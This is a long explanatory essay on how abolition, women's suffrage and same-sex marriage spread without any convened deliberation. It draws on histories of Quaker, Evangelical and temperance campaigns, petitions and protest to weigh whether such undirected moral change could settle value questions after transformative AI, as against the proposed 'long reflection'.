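# How moral consensus changed without a convened deliberation: abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage

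## The question and the three histories in outline

In 1780 the law allowed one person to own another in every European colony in the Americas. No country let women vote in national elections, and none let same-sex couples marry. Today no government legally recognizes the ownership of people, women can vote almost everywhere that men can, and same-sex couples can marry in about forty countries. Philosophers who write about moral progress, meaning moral change that is an improvement by some stated standard, cite these changes as examples more often than almost any others.

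Abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage came about through *undirected moral change*, a shift in what a society holds right that no one designed or supervised as a whole, though many people in it acted on purpose. Over decades, Quakers petitioned, enslaved people rebelled, politicians weighed electoral advantage, judges wrote opinions and older generations died, and together these produced the change. A *convened deliberation*, by contrast, is a process that someone sets up on purpose, with chosen participants and a mandate, to reason about what ought to be done. There was no such process that established that slavery was wrong, or that women should vote, and whose conclusion society then adopted.

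### An argument from the past

One can build an argument about the future on this record. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would raise questions of value on which people have no agreed answers. Do any computer systems have interests that count morally? Should humanity settle other star systems, and on whose terms? The argument runs like this:

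1. The abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage were large moral improvements.
2. No convened deliberation produced them.
3. So campaigns, bargains, lawsuits, revolts and the succession of generations can produce large moral improvements.
4. These processes will go on working after transformative AI.
5. So people can leave the hard questions of value to them, and need not convene anything.

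Much depends on what "can" means. Anything that has happened once can happen, but to leave a question to a process, we need the process to get such questions right fairly reliably, and before anyone takes an irreversible step. Undirected change ended slavery in the Americas, but it took more than three centuries and did nothing for the people who died enslaved in the meantime.

A more modest version is comparative. Someone might grant that undirected change is slow and wasteful but still prefer it because they think a body charged with settling morality for everyone would do worse. To judge this version, we need to know what the alternative is.

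### The long reflection

The most ambitious alternative is the *long reflection*, a proposal that humanity, once safe from extinction, should spend a long period working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and his colleague Toby Ord discussed it at more length in *The Precipice* (2020). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements. In one, MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with almost no risk of extinction and as few decisions as possible locked in. He hopes that people with different values would converge on an aim they could all support. Failing that, they might compromise and devote different parts of civilisation to different goods.

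The suggested lengths differ by a factor of thousands. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's reference wiki, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in another interview. Nobody derived these figures from an account of how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill argues by proportion that if civilisation may last for billions of years, ten thousand years is like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

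Ord's version is milder than you would expect from the numbers. In the passages MichaelA quotes, life and progress in most fields continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. People can act before they finish the inquiry, but they need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each bold and possibly irreversible step.

The EA Forum entry notes that Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson object to the proposal because getting the risk of extinction close to zero would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection was supposed to inform those same decisions. A reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could stop people from acting on their own in the meantime, short of a totalitarian world government, and MichaelA replied that he did not think anyone had a detailed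 answer. The researcher Lukas Gloor, quoted in the same collection, doubts that a long and careful reflection is even the most likely outcome. If he is right, undirected change matters whether or not anyone prefers it, because it is what will happen if nobody arranges an alternative.

MacAskill's case for the reflection begins with the history of slavery. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that are just as bad, and should give themselves time to find out which. The argument from undirected change starts from the later part of the same history, when people came to reject slavery without setting aside ten thousand years to reflect.

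The practical difference between the two processes is less clear than it looks. When Arden Koehler interviewed Ord for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she asked whether the long reflection might turn out to look like ordinary politics. Ord agreed that present political discourse is very poor. He wanted a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce reflecting who happened to hold power. On his account, billions of people might take part in either process, but the difference is that in the reflection they would be trying to find the right answer and holding themselves to a standard for having found it.

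### Belief, norm and law

The statement "society came to reject slavery" conflates three things that can change separately. *Private belief* is what individuals think is right. A *public norm* is a pattern of behavior that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who does not. *Law* is what the state permits, requires and enforces.

Belief can change long before the other two do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* summarises the philosopher Anthony Appiah's argument that many people thought the slave trade immoral long before Britain abolished it, and that the same was true of footbinding in imperial China. In his account, collective shame and a concern for honour finally got people to act. If Appiah is right, a history of the arguments against the slave trade will not explain why it ended when it did.

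People can also keep following a norm they don't believe in. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, found that in Sudan neither information about the harm to health nor moral argument about bodily autonomy and equality ended female genital cutting. Families were responding to what others around them expected regarding chastity, beauty and parental love, and reasoning worked when it aimed to redefine those expectations. People in that position may privately see no value in the practice and still continue it.

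Law can change before practice does. In 2023 Nepal's Supreme Court issued an interim order allowing same-sex couples to register their marriages temporarily. According to *Nepal* (2026), published by ILGA Asia, a regional federation of LGBTI groups, the home ministry told local offices to enter these couples in a separate record. Some offices turned couples away because staff had not heard of the order or did not understand it, and the couples who did register still lacked rights over property, inheritance and adoption. The gap between law and practice was far larger for American women's suffrage. The constitutional amendment of 1920 covered all women, yet officials in the Southern states kept most Black women from voting until the 1960s.

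People may stop condemning something without coming to believe that it is morally acceptable. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23% of American adults called homosexuality morally acceptable, 39% called it unacceptable, and 37% said it was not a moral issue. Most of those who do not condemn it therefore do not treat it as a question of right and wrong. That may well be the right view, but it differs from the conviction that slavery is an outrage, and different processes may produce it.

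### Undirected is not the same as unreasoned

Campaigners, judges and legislators argued constantly about these changes, often very well. But none of them had the task of settling the question for everyone.

Nepal's court rulings show the difference between cumulative argument and a convened deliberation. The court recognised gender and sexual minorities as a protected group in 2008, and held in 2013 that choosing a partner is a personal matter. In 2017 it accepted a lesbian couple's foreign marriage for immigration purposes. On 18 June 2026 it ordered the government to give same-sex couples full marriage rights. According to ILGA Asia, that ruling relied on the reasoning of the earlier cases. The argument accumulated over eighteen years, but the judges were applying one country's constitution to the petitioners in front of them. They had no mandate to ask what marriage ought to be, and no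 authority over anyone outside Nepal. Ireland comes closer to an exception, since a convention of citizens and politicians discussed same-sex marriage before the country voted on it.

Scholars dispute how much argument contributed to these changes. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that people mostly reason to defend judgements they have already made. If so, more debate may only entrench their views. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give reasoning a larger role. They argue that people notice when their feelings about one case conflict with their beliefs about another, and adjust over time, as many did over gay rights. Elizabeth Anderson, drawing on British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement, argues that good arguments alone seldom move people whose power shields them from criticism, but that protest can force them to reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy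 sets out all three positions.

The dispute matters to the argument from undirected change. If Kumar and Campbell are right, or Anderson is, then much of what worked in the three histories was reasoning by many people in many places. Their success would then be weak evidence for doing without deliberation, and might even support those who, like the philosopher Philip Kitcher, want to make moral progress "more systematic, more frequent, and more secure". If Haidt is closer to the truth, other forces produced the changes, and it becomes more important to ask whether those forces tended to favour what was right.

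### The dates

| History | Year | Country | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | 1807 | Britain | Ban on the slave trade | Parliament |
| | 1833 | Britain | End of slavery in most of the empire, starting in 1834 | Parliament |
| | 1865 | United States | End of slavery, except as punishment for crime | Congress and the states, by constitutional amendment |
| | 1888 | Brazil | End of slavery, the last country in the Americas | Parliament and the princess regent |
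| Women's suffrage | 1893 | New Zealand | National vote for women, the first self-governing country | Parliament |
| | 1918 | Britain | Vote for women over 30 who met a property qualification | Parliament |
| | 1920 | United States | Ban on denying the vote because of sex | Congress and the states, by constitutional amendment |
| | 1928 | Britain | Vote for women on the same terms as men | Parliament |
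| | 1971 | Switzerland | Vote for women in federal elections | Male voters, by referendum |
| Same-sex marriage | 2001 | Netherlands | First nationwide law in force | Parliament |
| | 2015 | Ireland | First legalisation by popular vote | Voters, by referendum |
| | 2015 | United States | Constitutional right to marry | Supreme Court |
| | 2026 | Nepal | Order for full marriage rights, the 39th or 40th country | Supreme Court |

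The three changes happened unevenly. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Britain banned the trade in enslaved people 26 years before it legislated against owning them. Denmark created registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 1989, twelve years before such couples could marry under the Dutch law. Swiss women waited 78 years longer than women in New Zealand for the national vote.

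Counts of the countries that now have same-sex marriage differ, largely because they treat Nepal differently. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gave 38 in May 2025. *Nepal Supreme Court rules in favour of equal marriage* (St. Palmer, 2026) calls Nepal the 40th, while other tallies make it the 39th. Pew Research Center had already listed Nepal among the countries that legalised same-sex marriage in 2024, because of the interim arrangements there.

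On any of these counts, the countries where same-sex marriage is legal are a minority, with about a fifth of the world's people. Pew's surveys of 2022 and 2023 found that 92% of adults in Sweden and 2% in Nigeria favoured legal same-sex marriage. "Consensus" fairly describes the world's stated view of slavery, and nearly does so for women's suffrage. For same-sex marriage it describes only some countries, and even in the United States 34% of adults still opposed legal same-sex marriage in 2023.

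### Two tests

Religious groups, mass campaigns, economic interests, revolt and war, electoral bargaining, courts and generational turnover all helped determine when these reforms happened.

One question is what drove the change. A campaign may depend on cheap print and a literate public, a political bargain on politicians who need new voters, and a revolt on rulers who need the rebels' labour. A process that depended on such conditions gives grounds for confidence about the future only if those conditions, or substitutes for them, will still exist.

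The other question is whether the process would have carried a bad cause as readily as a good one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a process brings victory to eight in ten good causes. If it also brings victory to eight in ten bad ones, winning is no evidence that a cause is good, and the share of good causes is the same among the winners as among all the causes people pushed. If only two in ten bad causes win, and good and bad causes start out equally common, a winner is four times as likely to be good as bad.

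The three histories cannot supply the second of those figures, because people pick them out for having ended well. Finding it also requires looking at what the same processes did for causes that hardly anyone now defends. In the United States, for example, earnest reformers supported the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit, state legislatures voted for it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1927. Calling that cause bad presupposes a standard. The standard used here, that hardly anyone now defends it, is a stopgap because it relies on present opinion, but it is good enough for a first sorting of the processes.

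## Religious groups that made opposition a duty

By the 1780s many people in Britain thought slavery was wrong, but very few of them were doing anything about it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, regards this as normal. He compares it to eating meat, which he told 80,000 Hours he does a lot even though he thinks killing animals for food is cruel and unnecessary. Lord Dartmouth, the minister responsible for Britain's colonies in the early 1770s, privately disliked the slave trade but upheld it in office.

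In a few places, some people came to feel that they had to act on their disapproval of slavery, and why they did is a puzzle. The Quakers were the first to act as a community, and they began with their own members.

### How the Quakers gave up slaveholding

The Quakers, formally the Society of Friends, are a Protestant group that arose in England in the mid-seventeenth century. They rejected war and had no priesthood, so anyone could speak at worship. They also bought, sold and inherited slaves. In Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, the historian Marcus Rediker writes that most Quakers in Philadelphia in the 1730s owned slaves, as did at least three of their four leaders.

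Early objections to slavery failed. In 1688 a group of German Quakers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, protested against slavery to their local meeting. The meeting answered that it was "not expedient for us to meddle with it here", in a note reproduced on the history site Bunk, and passed the protest upwards. The yearly meeting, which made the rules for Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, declined to judge the question because it affected Quakers in so many other places.

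Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, a Quaker history published in 1843, reprints the rulings that followed. In 1696 the yearly meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. Quakers from Chester, south-west of Philadelphia, asked for something stronger in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. In 1716 the yearly meeting replied that members should avoid buying newly imported slaves, so as not to offend those who objected, but called this "only caution and not censure". From 1743 local meetings had to report regularly on whether their members were following the advice, though a Quaker who bought a slave was still in good standing.

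The Quaker Benjamin Lay had been a sailor and a shopkeeper in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than be whipped again. At the yearly meeting of 1738, he protested against slavery by running a sword through a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice, spattering the slave owners with imitation blood. The Quaker board that vetted publications condemned his book against slavery, and his meeting disowned him, removing him from its list of members.

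John Woolman, a quieter man from New Jersey, appealed to people individually. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it but told both seller and buyer that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. By 1756 he was refusing such work. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* describes how a dying neighbour asked him to write a will leaving a slave to one of the man's children. Woolman declined and persuaded him to free the slave.

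The rulings became stricter from the 1750s. In a 1754 letter, the yearly meeting asked members to "make their case our own" and consider how they would feel as slaves. In 1758 it excluded from its business meetings anyone who continued to buy or sell slaves, refused their donations, and sent Woolman and three others to visit slaveholders at home. In 1774 it made trading in slaves grounds for disownment unless the offender repented and made amends. In 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest, it told local meetings to disown members who would not free the people they held.

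Few Quaker slaveholders refused to free their slaves. The Philadelphia monthly meeting disowned seven slaveholders in 1778 and one in 1779, and by 1783 it could report that no member owned a slave. Some Quakers also paid freed people for their past labor. In 1779 a committee in New Garden, Pennsylvania, worked out what one family owed a freed man named Caesar for his years as a slave after turning 21. It settled on five pounds a year for nine years, leaving out a year for the cost of nursing him through smallpox, and the heirs who were present and of age agreed to pay.

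In their own history, the Quakers credit patient persuasion for all this. Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia physician who wrote the first biography of Lay, thought only a temper as violent as Lay's could have roused people. Some of the rich slave owners who had blocked action at the yearly meeting also died in the 1740s and early 1750s, according to PBS's *Quaker Activists, Achievements, and Impending Revolution*. The records do not show how much each of these contributed.

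### Why this group, and why there

Brown's explanation starts with the Quakers' lack of a fixed creed, which meant that nobody could dismiss an opponent of slavery as unorthodox. Critics could also appeal to values that all Quakers professed, arguing that slavery depended on violence and made slave owners rich and proud. By the mid-eighteenth century, many members feared that they had become less devout than their grandparents and too much like everyone else. Giving up slaves was a way to recover what made them different. In its 1758 ruling, the yearly meeting also pointed to the ongoing frontier war, which it took as a judgement from God, and gave thanks that no Quaker had yet died in it.

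On this account, Quakers first opposed slavery to be better Quakers, and Brown calls their opposition a purity test. They were not yet trying to change the law or anyone else's behaviour.

Quakers tolerated dissent only up to a point, and they disowned Lay. But a disowned Quaker could still attend worship, so Lay kept coming and arguing against slavery. A church that could excommunicate him and permanently bar him from worship might not have heard those arguments again.

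Many Quakers also lived in Barbados in the late seventeenth century. They had the same faith and lack of a creed, and some of them spoke against slaveholding, but the others soon silenced them. Almost nine in ten people on the island were enslaved, compared with about one in ten in Philadelphia. Brown concludes that Quakers were able to question slavery where they saw it every day but could do without it. That condition is hard to meet, and it concerns what people would lose by giving up slavery more than how wrong slavery was.

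### Taking the cause to the public

A sect could free its own slaves without threatening slavery elsewhere. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, did the most to spread the case against slavery beyond the sect, sending antislavery pamphlets throughout the colonies and England. When American colonists began to claim natural rights against Parliament, he asked why enslaved people did not have them too.

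Wealthy Quakers in London approved of what the American Quakers had done, since they had to give up almost nothing themselves. They were much less keen when the Americans asked them to lobby Parliament, because they did not want to draw attention to themselves by attacking a trade on which the empire depended. The American Revolution, in which each side blamed the other for slavery, made the subject one that respectable people could raise. In 1783 the London Quakers petitioned Parliament, and in 1787 nine Quakers and three Anglicans formed the committee that began the national campaign against the slave trade.

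Brown calls what such people stood to gain *moral capital*, the credit that a person, group or nation earns by taking a stand that others admire, and can then use for other purposes. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that Britons who had just lost a war and most of their American colonies badly wanted to feel worthy again, and that opposing the slave trade let them do so. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief organiser, was in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown thinks every abolitionist except Benezet had another aim that mattered to them at least as much as opposing slavery.

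Brown does not think mixed motives made the abolitionists insincere. People take up a cause because it connects with the rest of their lives, and Clarkson gave twenty years to this one before Parliament banned the slave trade. But mixed motives did affect what the abolitionists asked for. By Brown's account, none of them took much interest in what enslaved people wanted, and nearly all expected freed people to go on working much as before.

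People can earn moral capital for a stand only if an audience is ready to admire it, so they can earn it for bad causes as well as good ones. Opponents of slavery earned it in Britain, where few people owned slaves and many already felt uneasy about slavery, but a minister in South Carolina could earn just as much by defending slavery.

### The Evangelicals

The Quakers were too few to move Parliament without the Evangelicals, Protestants in several denominations who stressed personal conversion and had grown out of the religious revivals of the 1730s and 1740s. Evangelicals did not object to slavery at first. The historian John Coffey recounts in *Evangelicals, Slavery & the Slave Trade* that John Newton had a full religious awakening while he was captain of a slave ship. Newton left the trade in 1754 because of a minor stroke. Ten years later he published a memoir of his sins that did not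 count slave trading among them, and he condemned the trade only in 1788. He wrote that "inattention and interest" had kept him from seeing that it was wrong.

By then, Quaker writings and the talk of liberty in America had changed many Evangelical minds. William Wilberforce, a young member of Parliament who had undergone an Evangelical conversion in 1785, became the campaign's spokesman there. The campaign could also draw on Evangelical organisations. In 1823 Clarkson proposed building a new antislavery network from the mailing lists of the Methodists, a missionary society and a Bible society. Coffey reports in *William Wilberforce and the Ambiguities of Christian Antislavery* that about 90% of English Methodists signed petitions against slavery in the early 1830s.

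Coffey says that most scholars reject the claim that Evangelical belief led to abolition, and the American South shows why. Evangelicals everywhere wanted above all to win converts. Caribbean planters obstructed missionaries because they did not want their slaves to read the Bible or hear that they were equal in Christ, so British Evangelicals came to see slavery as an obstacle to the gospel. Many planters in the American South let the missionaries in, and Evangelicals there came to accept slavery. Since Evangelicals in both places held the same belief, whether they opposed slavery depended largely on how the slaveholders behaved.

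### A temperance union and the vote

The women's suffrage movement drew on religious organisation differently. Protestant women in the United States formed the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in 1874 to fight the sale of alcohol, which they blamed for poverty and violence in the home. Frances Willard, its president from 1879, persuaded members that they needed the vote to protect their families from drink. Women who would never have gone to a suffrage meeting could accept this argument from a society of churchgoers. Local branches did not have to take up suffrage, and many in the South did not. By the early 1890s the union had roughly 150,000 members, perhaps ten times as many as the main suffrage association.

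The union mattered even more in New Zealand. Mary Leavitt, an American organiser, toured the country in 1885 and founded branches in several towns. The members' early petitions against employing barmaids and selling alcohol to children failed, and they decided that politicians could safely ignore women who had no vote. In 1887 Kate Sheppard of Christchurch took charge of the union's suffrage work, which gave her a network of branches and speakers and a reason to write to them all. New Zealand women gained the vote in 1893.

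While the Quakers had asked their members to give up slaveholding, the temperance women were asking for the vote, and many wanted it as a way to restrict alcohol. As a result, brewers and publicans who might not have cared about women voting fought it as a threat to their trade. In Oregon, the suffrage leader Abigail Scott Duniway complained for years that temperance allies were causing suffrage measures to fail at the polls.

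### Churches on the other side

Opponents of all three changes also gave religious reasons, and often had better texts to cite. The Hebrew scriptures contain rules for the treatment of slaves, and early Christian teachers told slaves to submit to their masters. In 1751 George Whitefield, the most famous Evangelical preacher of the eighteenth century, cited Abraham's servants to argue that Christians could lawfully own slaves, and added that hot countries could not be farmed without them. Twelve years earlier he had denounced the cruelty of slave owners and left open whether Christians should buy slaves at all. Between these two statements he had acquired an orphanage in Georgia, and when he died he left more than fifty slaves on its land.

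American Methodists condemned slaveholding in 1784 and resolved to end it in their church, but failed. In 1844 their national conference told James Andrew, a bishop from Georgia who had become a slaveholder through inheritance and marriage, to stop acting as a bishop while he owned slaves. The southern Methodists left and set up their own church the next year. Baptists in the South did the same in 1845, after a national mission board said it would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries. The Methodists and Baptists lost the South over rules milder than the Quakers', which had driven out only a handful of members. Southern slave owners then belonged to churches in which hardly anyone would challenge them.

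Some of the same people used the argument against women's rights. Robert Dabney, a Presbyterian theologian in Virginia, published a biblical defence of slavery in 1867 and an attack on women's rights in 1871. In both he appealed to an order of authority set by God. Cardinal James Gibbons, the leading Catholic bishop in the United States, opposed women's suffrage, arguing that politics would draw women away from the home. Suffragists were wary of a religious fight. After Elizabeth Cady Stanton published *The Woman's Bible*, a commentary attacking scripture's treatment of women, the national suffrage association voted in 1896 to dissociate itself from the book.

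Organised religion mostly opposed same-sex marriage. In 2008 the Mormon church urged its members to give time and money to a ballot measure ending same-sex marriage in California. Catholic bishops also backed the measure, which passed. Other churches changed their position. The United Church of Christ endorsed same-sex marriage in 2005, and the Episcopal Church and the largest Presbyterian church in the United States opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2015. The United Methodist Church lifted its ban on such weddings in 2024, after about a quarter of its American congregations had left. These churches generally changed with public opinion or after it, and no religious body made support for same-sex marriage a duty, as the Quakers had done with opposition to slavery.

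### What a committed minority is good for

Unlike most organisations, a religious group that makes a cause a duty can supply people who will work at it for decades without winning, and who already have meeting places, money and a way to reach one another. That avoids the problem Brown describes. A Quaker in 1776 could no longer deplore slavery while keeping his slaves, because his neighbours would visit him and ask about it.

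The Quakers made the sacrifice themselves, which is decent evidence that they were sincere, since people seldom do that for a cause that merely suits them. This is one reason to expect the process to favour good causes. But sincere people can be wrong, and the members of the temperance union who fought for Prohibition were also sincere.

Wilberforce likewise brought the same faith and many of the same friends to both his main campaigns. In 1787 he wrote in his journal that God had set him two great objects, "the suppression of the slave trade and the reformation of manners". By manners he meant public morals. The society he founded to reform them prosecuted a bookseller in 1797 for publishing Thomas Paine's *The Age of Reason*, an attack on the Bible.

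Quakers have since used their method both to support same-sex relationships and to oppose them. In 2009 Quakers in Britain resolved to marry same-sex couples and asked the government to change the law. In 2015 the elders of an evangelical Quaker body in the American Northwest moved to expel a congregation in Portland, Oregon, because it accepted same-sex relationships.

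## Mass campaigns and the testimony of those excluded

The Quakers could make their own members free their slaves, but only Parliament could ban the slave trade. Most Britons who agreed with the Quakers had no vote, and Quakers could not sit in the House of Commons because they would not swear the oath. A campaign had to give these people another way to pressure politicians.

### Petitions, prints and sugar

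The committee that formed in London in May 1787 campaigned against the slave trade but not against slavery. Many supporters missed the distinction, and by August 1788 the committee was publicly denying that it had ever planned to end slavery, even gradually. In its first year it printed 76,758 copies of pamphlets and reports, according to *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998).

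Thomas Clarkson collected the evidence. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* puts his travels around Britain at more than 35,000 miles. A Liverpool shipbuilder got him the muster rolls of slave ships, which let him show how many of their sailors died. In Bristol, supporters introduced him to Alexander Falconbridge, a former slave-ship surgeon who later testified to the government's inquiry. Clarkson also drew up 145 questions to help local supporters find useful witnesses.

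The campaign's most famous image came from a local committee. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* recounts how abolitionists in Plymouth turned a description of the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes* from parliamentary hearings into a diagram of Africans packed between the decks. The London committee soon printed its own version.

In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his kidnapping in Africa, the Atlantic crossing and his years as a slave. He promoted the book around Britain, and it went through nine editions in his lifetime. Some scholars doubt the chapters on Africa, because two records give his birthplace as Carolina. Equiano, Ottobah Cugoano and others formed the Sons of Africa, a group of Black abolitionists in London.

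Campaigners used petitions to apply pressure. Typically, prominent men asked the mayor to call a public meeting, the meeting approved a text, and townspeople signed it. These meetings were more planned than they looked. Huzzey quotes a Plymouth chemist who in 1825 advised a neighbouring town to hold a private meeting first to draft the petition and assign tasks.

| Year | Aim | Petitions | Signatures | What followed |
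|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | About 100 | 60,000 to 100,000 | An inquiry, and limits on crowding aboard ships |
| 1792 | The same | 519 | Up to 390,000 | The Commons voted for gradual abolition, and the Lords stalled |
| 1814 | Stop France from reviving its trade | About 800 | 750,000 | Britain pressed France to give the trade up |
| 1833 | End slavery in the colonies | More than 5,000 | About 1.3 million | Parliament passed the emancipation act |

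The signature totals are estimates. The range for 1788 comes from the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807*. For 1792, the historian Seymour Drescher extrapolated from 44 petitions, and Jones thinks Drescher's estimate is slightly high. Some local counts are more certain. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* gives 10,639 names for Manchester, more than a fifth of the town.

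After the Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88 in 1791, many people stopped buying West Indian sugar. Clarkson put their number at 300,000. Women organised no petitions of their own in 1792, but they bought the household's sugar, so the boycott gave them a part in the campaign. Jones finds that Clarkson used the boycott to recruit petitioners. The boycott also appealed to political radicals, and once Britain was at war with revolutionary France, opponents could present abolition itself as a French idea. In the summer of 1793 the London committee recommended giving up sugar but dropped the idea within weeks, by which time the campaign had collapsed.

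When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, no national petition drive was under way. Earlier petitions had kept Parliament returning to the question but had not forced a vote. The number of signatures is also not a simple measure of conviction. Huzzey describes the 1814 drive as abolitionism at its safest, since even Caribbean slave owners could support a demand that only France stop trading.

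The petition drive of 1833 was much larger, and one petition from women carried about 187,000 names. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that about a fifth of British men over 15 signed that year. Yet it finds that support for abolition in an MP's constituency did not affect how he voted on the issue. That weakens the idea that MPs were chasing votes, but it does not rule out an effect on the government, which had to decide whether to introduce a bill and was also reacting to a slave revolt in Jamaica.

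### Asking for the vote without having one

Petitions could show that many women wanted the vote, which opponents of women's suffrage often denied. In New Zealand, Kate Sheppard and other campaigners collected more than 9,000 women's signatures in 1891, nearly 20,000 in 1892 and almost 32,000 in 1893, the last being close to a quarter of the colony's adult women of European descent. Sheppard pasted the sheets of the largest petition into a roll some 270 metres long, and a member who supported suffrage unrolled it across the floor of the House.

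American campaigners had to persuade male voters again and again, because each state decided who could vote and most put the question to a referendum. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the main suffrage association, later counted 56 referendum campaigns and 480 campaigns to get legislatures to hold referendums. Most failed. No state gave women the vote between 1896 and 1910. California did so in 1911 by fewer than 4,000 votes. New York's men voted against women's suffrage in 1915 and for it in 1917, after organisers had gathered the signatures of more than a million women who wanted the vote.

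In Britain, the Women's Social and Political Union, led by Emmeline Pankhurst, gave up on petitions. From 1905 its members interrupted meetings and sought arrest, and by 1912 they were breaking windows and setting fire to empty buildings. Historians still disagree about whether this helped. Martin Pugh thinks it reduced support for the cause, and the votes in Parliament seem to support his view. A suffrage bill passed its main Commons vote by 167 in 1911, and a similar bill lost by 14 in March 1912, weeks after a mass window-breaking in London. But Irish members had also changed sides, because they feared that a suffrage crisis would endanger self-government for Ireland.

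June Purvis and other defenders of the militants reply that decades of polite petitioning had failed to win the vote, and that militancy made suffrage impossible to ignore. The law-abiding societies also grew quickly in those years, to more than 50,000 members by 1914. The militants stopped when war broke out that August, and women over 30 got the vote in 1918. This timing fits both views, since ministers may have feared that militancy would resume or found it easier to give way once it had ended.

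### From benefits to love

American campaigners for same-sex marriage long argued that same-sex couples were denied the rights of married couples, such as visiting each other in hospital, inheriting and sharing a pension. In California in 2008, the campaign to keep same-sex marriage legal talked about discrimination and showed few gay couples in its advertisements. It lost, and campaigners also lost almost all of the more than thirty other statewide votes held before November 2012.

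After that defeat, the organisation Freedom to Marry, the think tank Third Way and campaigners in Oregon studied undecided voters. Most of these voters said that people like themselves married for love and commitment, but many said that gay couples wanted to marry for rights and benefits, or had no idea why they wanted to. The campaigners concluded that their own arguments had made gay couples seem to want something other than marriage. Their new advertisements showed couples who had been together for decades, and parents and grandparents who wanted to see them married.

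In November 2012, campaigners for same-sex marriage won all four statewide votes on it. In Maine, about 53% voted for a same-sex marriage law, roughly the same share that had voted to repeal one in 2009. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the campaigners' new message, because national support was already rising and more people vote in a presidential year. The research behind the new message was mostly surveys and focus groups, which can show how voters think but not what a campaign would have achieved with its old advertisements.

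### Protest as evidence

A campaign can win without being right, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that one kind of campaign tends to correct a society's moral mistakes.

Anderson's theory starts from the purpose of moral inquiry, which she describes in the Prindle Institute interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) as finding out "what we can will together", meaning rules that everyone who lives under them could accept. Whether people can accept a rule is partly a question of fact, and nobody can settle it for others just by thinking hard.

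People with power are especially likely to get moral questions wrong. Because they set rules that others have little choice but to follow, they can easily mistake compliance for consent. They can also hold sound principles but distort the facts when applying them. Anderson's example is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who believed in universal human rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but proposed to free slaves over several decades. According to Tam's summary in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that freed slaves would take revenge and wreck the economy, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

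Anderson argues that more discussion among the powerful does not correct this bias, because they share it. Slaveholders wrote many volumes claiming that their slaves were better off than factory workers in the North. A century later, white officials in the segregated South were willing to talk for as long as anyone liked, but nothing changed.

*Contention* can correct it. This is her word for the ways in which people reject the rules imposed on them and disrupt business as usual, such as strikes, boycotts, mass petitions and escapes. Contention makes a complaint harder for powerful people to keep ignoring, and it gives them information. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. A petition signed by hundreds of thousands of people shows that many cannot accept the rule.

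Anderson holds that the oppressed must take part themselves, because their allies share some of the bias. White abolitionists tended to offer slaves pity and protection, and Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full legal and political rights. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes another case, in which many opponents of slavery argued that slavery, not nature, caused any inferiority in slaves. Some people then used this well-meant argument to oppose freeing them immediately.

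Anderson compares contention to the double-blind trial in medicine, which makes a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing that it is true. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she adds *experiments in living*, in which people try out a new rule and see whether they can live with it. Emancipation was one such experiment, and in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) she argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped settle what freedom meant. White observers often called them lazy for growing their own food instead of working long hours on plantations, though the same observers admired white farmers for being their own bosses.

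If she is right, mass campaigns favour good causes, at least when the people burdened by a rule are the ones campaigning against it.

### Whose campaign was it?

Agnes Tam, another philosopher, objects that the British campaign does not fit the theory. Nearly all its founders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons. The Sons of Africa were few. Cugoano, writing as an African, demanded an end to slavery itself, when the committee was asking only for an end to the slave trade. Tam also argues that the public did not need its moral reasoning corrected. Most Britons already thought slavery wrong, and its defenders in Parliament talked about trade and avoided discussing justice.

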